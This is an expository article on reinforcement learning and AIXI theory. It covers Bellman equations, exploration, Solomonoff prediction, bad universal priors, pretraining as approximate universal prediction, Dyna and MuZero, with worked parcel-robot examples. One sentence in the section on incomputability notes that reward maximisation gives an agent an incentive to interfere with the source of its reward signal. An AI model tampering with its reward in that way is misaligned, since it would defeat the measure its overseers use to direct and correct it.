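# Combining learned prediction with reward maximisation: reinforcement learning as a route to human-level AI

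## Prediction, reward and choice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. The name comes from experimental psychology, where reinforcement means an event that makes an animal more likely to repeat the response that preceded it (Barto and Dietterich, *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, 2004). Researchers have used the method to train programs that play backgammon, chess and Go, to control robots and, more recently, to improve language models after their initial training on text. Some researchers regard it as a route to human-level AI, meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, though authors differ on the exact threshold.

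Their case rests on combining two abilities. A model learned from data can estimate what is likely to happen. An optimiser can use those estimates and a measure of success to search for the action with the highest expected score. Both are ordinary engineering techniques, but neither is enough alone, as a small example shows.

A delivery robot carries a parcel across a campus every morning by one of two routes. A delivery by the short route earns 10 points, because the parcel arrives sooner, and a delivery by the long route earns 8. If its route is blocked, the robot turns back and earns nothing. It has tried each route ten times, and found the short route clear seven times and the long route clear nine times.

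### Fitting a predictive model

A predictive model is a system trained on data to give probabilities for what it has not yet observed. The robot's model can be very simple: one number p for each route, the probability that the route will be clear tomorrow. Fitting the model means choosing p, and for that the designer needs a measure of how badly any candidate value does on the record. The usual measure is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to whatever actually happened. Averaged over the ten trips by the short route, it comes to

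L(p) = −(7 ln p + 3 ln(1 − p)) / 10

A model that puts the chance at 0.5 has an average loss of 0.693. The loss is 0.765 at 0.9 and 0.611 at 0.7. The last is the minimum, because the slope of L is zero only where 7/p equals 3/(1 − p). Log loss heavily penalises misplaced certainty. A model with p = 1 would have an infinite loss, because it gave no chance to what happened on three of the mornings.

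Large models work on the same principle but have far more adjustable parameters. They compute the probability from an input, such as the weather or a camera image, and training adjusts their parameters in small steps to lower the loss. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) formulates training robots on human demonstrations as maximising log-likelihood, which is log loss with the sign reversed. Such flexible models can overfit. For example, a model that takes the date as an input could give probability 1 to every recorded outcome and reach a loss of zero, yet be useless for predicting new outcomes. Barto and Dietterich describe the standard remedy, which is to add a complexity penalty to the loss.

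Suppose the robot has well-fitted probabilities of 0.7 that the short route is clear and 0.9 that the long one is. To choose between them, it also needs the rewards, which are 10 points for the short delivery and 8 for the long one. The expected score, meaning the average weighted by probability, is 0.7 × 10 = 7.0 for the short route and 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 for the long one, so the robot takes the long route. If the short delivery earned 12 points instead, its expected score would be 8.4, and the short route would be the better choice even though the long one is still more likely to be clear. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, identifies this way of choosing as an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility.

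More accurate predictions also don't always lead to better choices. The two routes break even when the short one has a 0.72 chance of being clear. If the true chance is 0.73 and the model estimates 0.71, that error of 0.02 is enough to send the robot the wrong way. A much less accurate model can still pick the right route. Suppose it estimates the chance of being clear as 0.2 for the short route and 0.5 for the other, when the true chances are 0.7 and 0.9. Both estimates are badly wrong, but they give the short route 2.0 points and the other 4.0, which is the correct ranking. Barto and Dietterich make the general point that a function can approximate the rewards very poorly and still be useful, provided that its highest point is in the right place.

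### Return, value and the Bellman equation

The robot is an agent, and everything it interacts with (paths, gates, weather, customers) is its environment. Murphy describes their exchange as a loop. The agent keeps an internal state, which summarises its situation, and follows a policy, a rule that maps that state to an action. The environment returns an observation, which the agent uses to update its state before acting again. In the simplest case, called a Markov decision process, the observation reveals everything about the present that is relevant to the future, so the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Real robots rarely observe this much. A camera image of a door may match many doors in the building, so the agent has to use its history to work out where it probably is.

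At each step, or at the end of a task, the agent receives a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. What it tries to make large is the return, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent does better by reaching it sooner. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction has no natural end, and it amounts to assuming a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction stops after the current step. γ therefore determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. For a machine that acts every tenth of a second, a γ of 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds.

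Returns depend on luck, which is why the theory works with expectations. The value of a state s under a policy π is the return that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π from there:

Vπ(s) = E{ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s, follow π }

The agent's objective is to find the policy with the highest value from wherever it starts. Prediction comes in because a policy's value is an expectation over the environment's probabilities, which the agent usually does not know and has to estimate.

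Adding a second step to the robot's morning shows how to calculate value when actions have later consequences. If the short route is clear, the robot arrives early and has time for one more errand. It can either try to deliver a second parcel, with an even chance of earning 10 points, or return an empty crate for a certain 2 points. If it takes the long route, it arrives late and can only return the crate. A blocked route ends the morning. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

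The method is to work backwards. From the early arrival the best errand is the second parcel, with an expected 5.0 points, so the value of arriving early is 5.0. The value of arriving late is 2.0. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, then gives the value of the start:

V(s) = maxₐ { R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

Here V is the value under the best possible policy, R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to the next state s′; the sum runs over all possible next states. In words, the value of a situation equals the expected reward of the best action now plus the discounted value of wherever that action is likely to lead. For the two routes the expression in braces is

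short: 7.0 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 5.0 + 0.3 × 0) = 10.15

long: 7.2 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 0) = 8.82

The long route still has the better immediate reward, but the short route now has a clearly higher discounted return. The short route's return is higher for any discount factor above about 0.12, so a robot would take the long route only if it gave very little weight to future rewards.

The result also depends on what the robot will do later. If its policy were to return the crate even after arriving early, the short route would be worth only 8.26 and the long route would be better. The equation therefore takes a maximum at every state, so that it compares first actions assuming the best actions follow.

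The equation replaces one search over whole sequences of actions with many small comparisons, each using the results of later ones. When a problem has few states and known probabilities, a computer can solve the equation exactly by working backward, a method called dynamic programming. Backgammon, with roughly 10²⁰ positions, is far too large for this, and most of the field's methods approximate the solution instead.

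### Why the agent has to explore

The calculations so far treated the probabilities 0.7 and 0.9 as exact, but each is an estimate from only ten trips. For the single delivery, the robot prefers the long route by 7.2 to 7.0. If it tried the short route ten more times and found it clear nine times, its record for that route would be 16 out of 20, the expected score would be 8.0, and it would choose the short route instead. Even one more clear morning would be enough, since 8 out of 11 gives 7.27. But a robot that always takes the route with the better estimate never gathers those data, so its record for the short route stays at seven out of ten.

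More careful fitting cannot repair this, because the agent's own choices determine what data it collects. The robot will find out if its estimate for the long route is too high, since it travels that way every morning, but nothing in its daily experience will correct an estimate for the short route that is too low.

A fuller treatment tracks how uncertain each estimate is. One method that Murphy sets out stores a probability distribution over the unknown chance of success and updates it by Bayes' rule after every trial. Suppose the robot starts by treating every chance between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After the ten trips, its average estimates are 8/12 for the short route and 10/12 for the long one, and the expected scores tie at 6.67. The earlier preference for the long route came from treating raw frequencies as probabilities. The routes still differ in their remaining uncertainty, with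 a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for the short route and 0.8 for the long one. If many mornings lie ahead, this favours trying the short route, because the robot would lose a few points if the route proved worse than estimated but would gain on every later morning if it proved better.

Exploration means trying actions to learn about them, and exploitation means using what the agent has already learned. If the original estimates were right, the robot would have lost 2 points in total by making the ten extra trips. If the short route is worth 8.0, switching to it gains 0.8 points a day.

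Computing the ideal balance is feasible for simple problems but infeasible for most others, so practitioners use rules of thumb. The simplest is ε-greedy, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. With ε at 0.1, the robot would take the short route on one morning in twenty and would need about 200 mornings to make ten trips by it. The rule is crude because the agent tries a nearly equal alternative no more often than a much worse one. In Boltzmann exploration, the probability of choosing an action rises with its estimated reward. At the standard setting in Murphy's comparison, the weaker of two options gets 45% of the trials when the gap in estimated reward is 0.2 points, as it is for the robot, and almost none when the gap is 8 points. Another approach adds a bonus to the reward of any action the agent has seldom tried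 in that state, which steers it towards what it knows least about.

### Correct answers and evaluations

Fitting the route model and choosing a route are different kinds of learning problem. Fitting the model is supervised learning, in which every training example pairs an input with the correct output. Each trip provides the correct output, clear or blocked, for the route the robot took. But when the robot chooses the long route and scores 8 points, it learns only how good that choice was, not whether the short route would have scored 10 and been the better choice.

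Barto and Dietterich illustrate this with a person walking around with a mobile phone, looking for a signal. The signal bars show how good the present spot is, but not where the best spot is or even which way to walk. The caller has to move around to find a place that works, but can go straight back to it next time. Barto and Dietterich therefore describe reinforcement learning as a combination of search and long-term memory.

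Search is logically necessary because an agent cannot tell which of two options is better by examining only one. Someone looking for a name in a telephone directory recognises it on sight and can stop. An agent choosing between two routes has to try both before it can compare them, so it must sometimes take the worse one.

Any supervised task can be turned into a reinforcement learning task by treating a smaller loss as a larger reward, although this only makes the task harder. Barto and Dietterich argue that the reverse conversion is impossible in general. Supervised learning aims for low average error over a fixed distribution of inputs, while a reinforcement learner chooses its own inputs and looks for the single best one.

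Their example of a car on a highway shows a further difference that arises with sequences of decisions. Suppose a program learns to steer by copying an expert, and copies correctly in 99.99% of the situations that the expert meets. Sooner or later it makes a mistake and puts two wheels off the road. The expert never did that, so the training data contain no example of how to recover, and the program may drive off the road altogether. A program that learns by practising experiences the consequences of its own errors. It receives a large negative reward for a crash, and it can learn to keep away from the edge of the lane because crashes tend to follow from driving there. Such practice can also allow a program to surpass its teachers. After the backgammon program TD-Gammon had learned from reward, human experts changed the way they played certain positions.

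The argument against copying is strongest when errors compound and the teacher's data are narrow. A broad enough set of demonstrations, including recoveries from mistakes, weakens the argument. ALVINN, an early self-driving project, took that approach and generated artificial examples of a car far out of position.

### With and without a world model

An agent can turn experience into a policy in two broad ways. A model-based agent learns a world model, which predicts how the environment responds to its actions, and uses it to choose actions or to train the policy. The agent fits this model by supervised learning. Each time it takes an action in some state and sees the next state and reward, it gets one more example of P and one of R. It can then plan by computing the predicted consequences of actions before taking any of them, as in the two-step calculation for the robot.

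A model-free agent does not learn a world model. It may store an estimate of the value of each action in each state, as the robot would if it recorded only the average scores, 7.0 and 7.2, and not the frequencies behind them. Or it may adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely when good returns follow. An agent that stores values still predicts future reward, but it does not predict how the world will change.

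The difference shows when circumstances change. Suppose the operator cuts the reward for the long route from 8 to 7 and tells the robot. A model-based robot multiplies 0.9 by 7, gets 6.3, and immediately switches to the short route. A model-free robot has no stored probability to multiply, so it keeps its average of 7.2 and needs about three more trips with below-average rewards before that figure drops below 7.0.

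Barto and Dietterich say that model-based methods typically need the fewest exploratory trials but tend to scale badly to very large problems. Their point about scaling dates from 2004, before deep neural networks became common in the field. Murphy likewise says that where real-world trials are expensive, the main drawback of model-free methods is the number of trials they need. A model-based agent, however, depends on its model, so a wrong value for P directly affects its choices.

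### The proposal

These definitions also apply beyond parcel delivery. Zhu writes the objective for a general agent as the same expected sum of rewards, averaged over many environments and tasks, with a single policy for all of them. The proposal is that better prediction and stronger optimisation will yield general intelligence if developers apply the combination to enough tasks. Its theoretical limit is AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run. The proposal draws support from the reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal can be expressed as maximising expected cumulative reward, and from a bolder thesis that Silver and colleagues published in 2021. As quoted in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2022), the thesis is that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward". In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*,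 Silver and Sutton (2025) forecast agents that will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience, whereas earlier systems relied on data that people had produced. The parcel robot had two routes and a reward that its operator could write in one line, but a general agent would need usable predictions in situations that nobody has recorded and a reward that still measures the right thing in those situations.

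## AIXI, the theoretical ideal

AIXI is a mathematical definition of a general agent. It starts with no data about its environment, treats every environment that a computer program could generate as possible, and plans for all of them together. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the main idea as replacing the true probabilities in the Bellman equation, which the agent does not know, with a universal prediction formula that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s.

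No computer can run AIXI, so it serves as a definition. Hutter points out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody has stated precisely what a driving program should compute. AIXI is his proposal for what a program should compute in any task that comes with a reward.

### Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff's formula deals with prediction alone. An observer sees a string of bits, x, and wants the probability of the next bit. The method assumes that some program p generated the string, and gives each program a starting weight of 2^−ℓ(p), where ℓ(p) is its length in bits. That is the chance of producing the program by flipping a fair coin for every bit, so each extra bit halves the weight. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation that any other computer can. The probability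 of seeing x is the combined weight of the programs that would print it:

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

The probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. This division applies Bayes' rule, removing programs that the data contradict and keeping the relative weights of the rest. Suppose the string so far is 0101 and only two programs fit it, a 6-bit program that repeats 01 forever and a 9-bit program that prints 0101 and then only 1s. Their weights are in the ratio 8 to 1, so the next bit is 0 with probability 8/9 and 1 with probability 1/9.

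The predictor's total error is bounded, even over an infinite sequence. Let K be the length of the shortest program that generates the whole sequence, called its Kolmogorov complexity. The error at each step is the square of 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. Hutter shows that the sum of these errors cannot exceed ½ ln 2 × K. If the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the limit is 347, so the predictor can give the correct bit less than an even chance at most 1,386 times. A similar bound holds when the source is random, with K now measuring the program that computes its probabilities. The predictor's probabilities then converge to the true ones, assuming only that some program could compute the true probabilities.

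### Adding actions and rewards

To turn the predictor into an agent, Hutter lets each program q stand for an environment. The program reads the agent's actions and returns a percept e after each one, consisting of an observation and a reward r. At step k, in a life of m steps, AIXI chooses the action

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) { (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q) }

The symbol in brackets after each max or Σ is what it ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs q that would turn the actions a₁ to aₘ into the percepts e₁ to eₘ, including the percepts the agent has already seen. This is Solomonoff's prior with actions as an extra input. The bracket before it is the total reward from now to the end of that future. Each Σ(e) averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the action with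 the highest average. The "argmax" at the front returns the best action itself rather than its value.

The two operations alternate because the agent sees each percept before it chooses its next action. If it fixed all its actions in advance, it could not respond to anything it learned along the way. The calculation works backward, as it did for the robot's two errands, but it uses whole histories instead of states and a weighted mixture of programs instead of known probabilities.

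### A case with two worlds

A case with two candidate worlds can be solved by hand. In both worlds, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. A risky action always gives a reward of 0 in the barren world and 1 in the rich world. The barren world has a 3-bit program and the rich world a 5-bit one, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.8 and 0.2 as shares of the total.

Judged on the next step alone, the risky action is a bad choice, since it has an expected reward of 0.2 against 0.5. But one attempt also reveals which world the agent is in. Suppose n steps remain. If the world is rich, the agent can repeat the risky action and collect n in total. If it is barren, the agent loses one step and plays safe for the rest, collecting 0.5(n − 1). The expected total is

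0.2 × n + 0.8 × 0.5(n − 1) = 0.6n − 0.4

Playing safe throughout earns 0.5n. Both totals are 2.0 at n = 4. With five steps left, the attempt is worth 2.6 and playing safe is worth 2.5. With ten left, the values are 5.6 and 5.0. So AIXI tries the risky action once if more than four steps remain, and otherwise never tries it.

AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, such as the random actions of ε-greedy, because its formula values information by what the agent can later do with it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe in *From AGI to ASI* that this differs from a novelty bonus, because AIXI stops exploring once further knowledge would no longer raise its expected reward.

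The threshold of four equals the odds against the rich world, which are 2 raised to the difference in program length, here 2². If the rich world's program had 13 bits instead of 5, the difference would be ten bits, and the agent would need more than 1,024 remaining steps for one attempt to be worthwhile. Planning does lead to exploration, but how much depends heavily on the prior.

### What the theory proves

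The convergence guarantee for prediction carries over to AIXI only for the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of those actions, and its estimate of its own policy's value approaches the true value. When the example has four steps or fewer, the agent correctly expects 0.5 from every safe action, but its beliefs about the risky one stay at 80 to 20 until the end.

AIXI also earns the highest expected reward of any agent when the average runs over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. Shane Legg and Hutter turned that average into a measure of intelligence in 2007. They took intelligence to mean the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and scored a policy π by

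Υ(π) = Σ(ν) 2^−K(ν) V(π, ν)

where ν ranges over the computable environments, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν, and V(π, ν) is the return that π can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the two worlds above were the only ones, with their weights rescaled to 0.8 and 0.2 so that they add up to 1, and life lasted ten steps. Always playing safe would then score 0.50, always taking the risk 0.20, and trying it once 0.56. The best policy on average is not the best in each world. In the barren one, the agent that tries the risk ends with 4.5 points and the cautious agent with 5.0.

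AIXI has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score by definition, because the score is the quantity AIXI maximises. Whether the score captures intelligence is a separate question. Genewein and colleagues mention the objection that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in the real world.

In 2003 Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, a stronger property than doing well on average, but he presented this as a claim rather than a theorem. He also gave two examples that limit what universal optimality could mean. In the first, the agent's first action leads irreversibly to a reward of either 1 or 0 at every step, and nothing indicates which action does which. Any agent that does well in one version of this environment fails completely in the other. In the second, only one of N answers is correct and the agent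 can only try them in turn. For a 20-bit password, that can take about a million attempts. A predictor facing an environment of complexity K makes a number of errors roughly proportional to K, whereas an agent may make about 2^K, because it has to find the rewarded action before it can learn from it.

### Bad priors

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language. The choice hardly matters for prediction. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed translation program, so changing the machine adds only a constant to the error bound. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no comparable guarantee against a bad choice of machine.

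Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, starts from an arbitrary computable policy, such as "always take the long route". They define an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They then choose a universal machine that gives this environment most of the weight. If its weight is 99%, an agent that leaves the long route can expect at most 1% of the maximum reward, so it stays as long as it expects more than that from the long route. While it stays, the 99% weight never changes, because this environment and the ordinary mixture predict exactly the same percepts on the long route.

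AIXI with a dogmatic prior has the same problem as the parcel robot that stopped trying the short route, except that the robot had collected ten observations first and AIXI may never collect one. The manipulation is also small. Leike and Hutter calculate that a machine with this bias needs only about seven extra bits to run any program written for the unbiased one. In pure prediction, seven bits raise the error bound by 2.4.

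These results remove most of what researchers had proved in AIXI's favour. An AIXI defined with one universal Turing machine can score close to the minimum on a Legg–Hutter measure that uses another, and any computable policy, even doing nothing, is nearly optimal under some choice of machine. Hutter had also shown that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that this is true of every policy, because some environment rewards following it and punishes any deviation from it. Laurent Orseau had already proved that AIXI fails to converge to the best behaviour in some computable environments.

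The damage depends on how typical such machines are. Leike and Hutter call their own constructions unnatural, and the proofs do not imply that an ordinary programming language would produce a dogmatic agent. But there is no accepted definition of a natural machine, so no theorem rules out the bad ones. Extra exploration is a partial remedy. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp converges to optimal average performance whatever the machine, but it has to take actions that it expects to be very dangerous or to lose a lot of reward. It can also meet the optimality criterion by entering a trap, because the best available behaviour there is easy to learn.

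### Incomputability and the agent's place in the world

AIXI cannot be run because it requires a sum over programs, and no general method can determine which programs will ever print a given output. Hutter proposed a bounded version, AIXItl, and showed that it outperforms any other agent limited to programs of length l and computing time t per step. AIXItl's own computing time grows as t × 2^l. This is about 10³⁰ times t for 100-bit programs, which are far shorter than any useful one.

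Incomputability also creates a conceptual problem. AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI. It therefore cannot represent itself as part of the world it is predicting, or correctly model a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) extends AIXI to reason over a class of environments that can include other universal agents. Genewein and colleagues credit this extension with addressing both problems. Reward maximisation raises a separate concern, because it gives an agent an incentive to interfere with whatever produces the reward signal.

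Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, built the first version of AIXI that a computer could feasibly run. They replaced its predictor and planner with methods that need less computation. The new predictor adapted context tree weighting, an algorithm that computes the exact Bayesian average over models in which the next symbol depends on a limited and variable number of recent symbols. The new planner used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of enumerating all of them. The results were encouraging in several small environments that the agent did not know in advance and could only partly observe.

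This showed that the theory could lead to a working algorithm, which had been an open question. However, the algorithm considers a much narrower set of hypotheses than AIXI does. A context tree can learn that one symbol tends to follow another, but it cannot represent an arbitrary program. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, concede that practical methods that scale remain elusive and that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

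### Pretraining as approximate universal prediction

They nevertheless argue that pretraining a large model to predict text can count as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor, and that the approximation improves with scale. Building a general agent would then mean adding planning and decision-making to the model. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) set out the argument about pretraining in detail in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*.

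Log loss rewards Bayesian prediction when the training data come from many different sources. For example, half the coins in a bag might land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, with each training sequence coming from one coin drawn at random. Of the sequences that start with heads, 82% continue with heads, so a model minimises its loss by predicting 0.82 after one head. Bayes' rule gives the same probability for an observer who is unsure which coin is in use. The model is never told about the coins or Bayes' rule, but the best possible predictor has to behave as if it inferred the coin from the flips. It does so with fixed parameters, using only the current sequence.

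The next step replaces the coins with programs. If every training sequence were the output of a random program on a universal machine, the same reasoning would make the ideal model identical to Solomonoff's predictor. In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on such data, with limits on program length and running time, and proved that the data approach Solomonoff's prior as those limits rise. They also proved that developers can favour interesting programs instead of sampling uniformly, as long as every finite program has some chance of being chosen. The last and loosest step treats the text, code and mathematics on the internet as the output of a very diverse collection of programs, heavily biased towards what people care about.

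The evidence is strongest for small problems, where researchers can compute the exact Bayesian answer. Trained networks matched it almost perfectly on coin flips, on sources whose statistics change without warning, and on the variable-length patterns that context tree weighting handles. For large models the evidence is indirect. A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a file needs few bits if a model predicts its contents well. Chinchilla 70B, a language model trained only on text, compressed image patches to 48.0% of their original size and speech to 21.0%, compared with 61.7% for PNG on images and 30.3% for FLAC on speech. This suggests that the model learned regularities more general than those of language. These figures exclude the size of the model, however, and including its parameters would make the compressed output about 140 times as large as the original gigabyte of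 data.

Theory also offers some support for the idea that prediction can replace some planning. Catt and colleagues described an agent, Self-AIXI, that predicts its own future actions instead of searching through all possible ones, and then picks the best next action. They proved that its expected return approaches AIXI's. There is also a model-free universal agent called AIQI. In practice, a network with 270 million parameters learned to predict a chess engine's evaluations of positions and reached a tournament rating of 2299 without any search. AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself, reached 2470 with search. But the network's training data came from an engine that searches, so the planning had already been done.

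### Testing the argument

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (January 2026) disputes the inference from good compression to universal prediction. It argues that a low loss does not establish that a model weights hypotheses by 2^−ℓ(p) over all programs, because the model may have learned a much more restricted class. This is logically correct, and Genewein and colleagues accept much of it in their review. They write that even very large Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a bounded context and are not universal, and that no human dataset covers the outputs of all programs. Their claim is about a limit that training could approach, so a gap in present models does not refute it.

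The Bayesian argument gives no guarantee outside the training distribution, where the gap between a trained network and the exact predictor can still be large. Transformers that had matched context tree weighting after training on sequences of 256 symbols failed badly on sequences of 1,024, while the exact algorithm still worked well.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, found that a predictor with near-ideal average loss can still make large errors in particular environments, even within the training distribution. If its total loss on that distribution exceeds the ideal by a small amount η, its extra squared prediction error is at most 0.69η when averaged over environments. In a single environment of complexity K, however, the extra error can be as large as η × 2^K, up to a constant. Suppose η is 0.01 bits and a certain opening occurs once in 2²⁰ sequences, about one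 in a million. A model could replace its next 10,485 predictions after that opening with 50/50 guesses without exceeding the 0.01-bit excess loss. In a predictable environment that always starts this way, those guesses would add about 5,200 to the squared error. By comparison, the ideal predictor's total squared error is at most 14 in an environment with a prior weight of 2^−20.

Li and Teng constructed this as a worst case and do not show that training produces such models, but an excellent average score cannot rule them out. Their result also suggests a remedy, which is to reserve a fixed share of the training data for an important but rare family of tasks. The bound for that family then depends on the share and no longer on how rare the tasks were.

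A model that learns to predict from records of someone else's actions can also make mistakes when it starts to act. Suppose the records come from a courier who hears every morning which routes are clear and takes the short route only when it is clear. If the model later chooses the short route itself, it may treat its own choice as evidence that the route is clear. Genewein and colleagues call such errors causal delusions, and say that avoiding them requires training in which the model acts and observes the results. On this account, reward training or some other form of interaction would have to correct the predictor as well as supply the planner.

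The review also reports that models can fail to act on what they know. In one benchmark, the frontier models of the time could explain how to play tic-tac-toe perfectly but failed to play it that way. Such results go out of date quickly, and *From AGI to ASI* lists among recent achievements of AI systems the porting of a 500,000-line codebase to another programming language in under two weeks, which took a very long series of correct actions. Current systems combine pretraining with reward training and software that organises their work, so their success is consistent with combining prediction and reward maximisation but does not show which component is responsible. Genewein and colleagues leave open how far such additions to pretraining match the planning half of AIXI. They describe their arguments as neither complete nor conclusive, and name continual learning, very long contexts and robust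 planning as present weaknesses.

Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, analysed agents that plan with an approximate universal predictor. The planner decides which situations arise, and it tends to favour those for which the model's forecasts are too optimistic. Suwandi defined κ as the largest factor by which the agent's policy makes a situation more common than it was in training. If the parcel robot took the short route on one morning in twenty while collecting its data, a policy that takes it every morning has a κ of 20 for a single morning and 400 for two in a row. Suwandi proved that this factor can multiply the penalty found by Li and Teng, giving errors of the order of κ × η × 2^K. If the training data never include an action that the policy takes, κ is infinite and a low training loss guarantees nothing about the result. The guarantees also require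 η to be small on the kind of interactions the agent will have, which a low loss on unrelated text does not establish.

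## Agents that learn a model and plan with it

Suwandi's bounds concern agents that plan with a learned predictor, and researchers have built such agents since about 1990. The predictor they need is a world model. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write it as a probability distribution

p(s′, o′, r | s, a)

over the next state s′, the next observation o′ and the reward r. An agent can use the model to generate extra training experience, to search for a good action just before acting, or to train a policy entirely on predicted events, which researchers call training in imagination.

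### Extra experience: Dyna

Dyna dates from 1990, and Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, summarised the first results. The agent stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state, as a model-free agent might, but it also records what each action led to. The version called Dyna-Q repeats this loop:

1. Take an action a in the current state s, and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
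2. Record in the world model that a in s led to r and s′.
3. Move the estimate towards the new evidence: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β { r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) }, where the maximum is over the next actions a′.
4. Do the following k times: choose a state and an action, take their r and s′ from the world model instead of the environment, and apply the update in step 3.
5. Go back to step 1.

The step size β, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the estimate. The algorithm takes real steps as input and produces a table of values, and the policy is to take the action with the highest value. Step 4 is the planning, which uses computing time but requires no further trips.

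Suppose the parcel robot has to pass through three doors in a row to earn 1 point, with γ at 0.9 and β at 1. On its first trip only the last door gets a value, 1.0, because the states beyond the first two doors still have a value of 0. The second trip gives the middle door 0.9, and the third gives the first door 0.81. With a world model, the robot can compute the values 0.9 and 0.81 before its second trip by using its records to update the middle door and then the first.

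Sutton tested the idea in a maze of 6 by 9 cells, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. He compared agents that made 0, 10 or 100 planning updates per real step, averaging the results over 100 runs. The agent with 100 updates had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip. The agent without planning improved much more slowly because each trip added only one step to the part of the route it had learned.

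A learned model can also go out of date. In another maze, Sutton blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one, which the Dyna-Q agents reliably found after about 800 steps. When he instead opened a shortcut and left the old path clear, only one version found it. That version added a bonus of b√n to the reward of any action last tried n steps ago, where b is a small constant. The other agents kept to the old path, which still worked, like the parcel robot that never retries the short route. A small drawback of the bonus was that the agent sometimes left a good path when nothing had changed.

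Sutton's 1991 article *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* points out that because Dyna plans in the background, the agent can respond to an observation at once, without planning first.

### Searching before each action

Model-predictive control plans afresh at every step. It takes the current state, a world model and a measure of success, and outputs a single action. Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Learning with World Models*, name the cross-entropy method as a typical way to search for that action. The agent draws many random sequences of actions, predicts the outcome of each with the model and keeps the best few. It then draws new sequences similar to those and repeats the process several times. The agent carries out only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again.

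Replanning makes up for moderate errors in the model. Suppose a cart has to travel 10 metres, and its model predicts that a full push moves it 1 metre when the true distance is 0.9. If the cart makes the ten planned pushes without measuring its position, it stops at 9 metres. If it measures its position and replans after every push, it finds after the tenth that 1 metre is left, makes an eleventh push and reaches 9.9.

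Long predictions are slow and accumulate errors, so some controllers predict only a few steps ahead and add a learned estimate of the value of the last predicted state. TD-MPC2, a common baseline in robot control, works this way.

### MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, whose model predicts only the immediate reward, the value of the situation and the policy, meaning the probability of choosing each action. It does not predict every pixel of a video game's next screen, because most pixels have no bearing on the choice of action.

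MuZero has three networks. The first turns recent observations into a hidden state, a set of numbers with no prescribed meaning. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a reward and the next hidden state, so the program can apply it repeatedly to look several moves ahead. The third computes a policy and a value from any hidden state.

Before each move, MuZero runs a fixed number of simulations, 800 in board games and 50 in Atari games. Each starts at the current state and works down a tree of possible futures, taking at every point the action with the highest score:

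Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average return found so far after action a, P(a) is the probability that the policy gives it, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N is the total for all actions. The factor c is about 1.25 and grows slowly with N. When a simulation reaches an untried action, MuZero uses the model to add one new state to the tree, then updates the averages along the path with the predicted reward and value. After the simulations, it chooses its real move, picking each action with a probability that rises with N(a).

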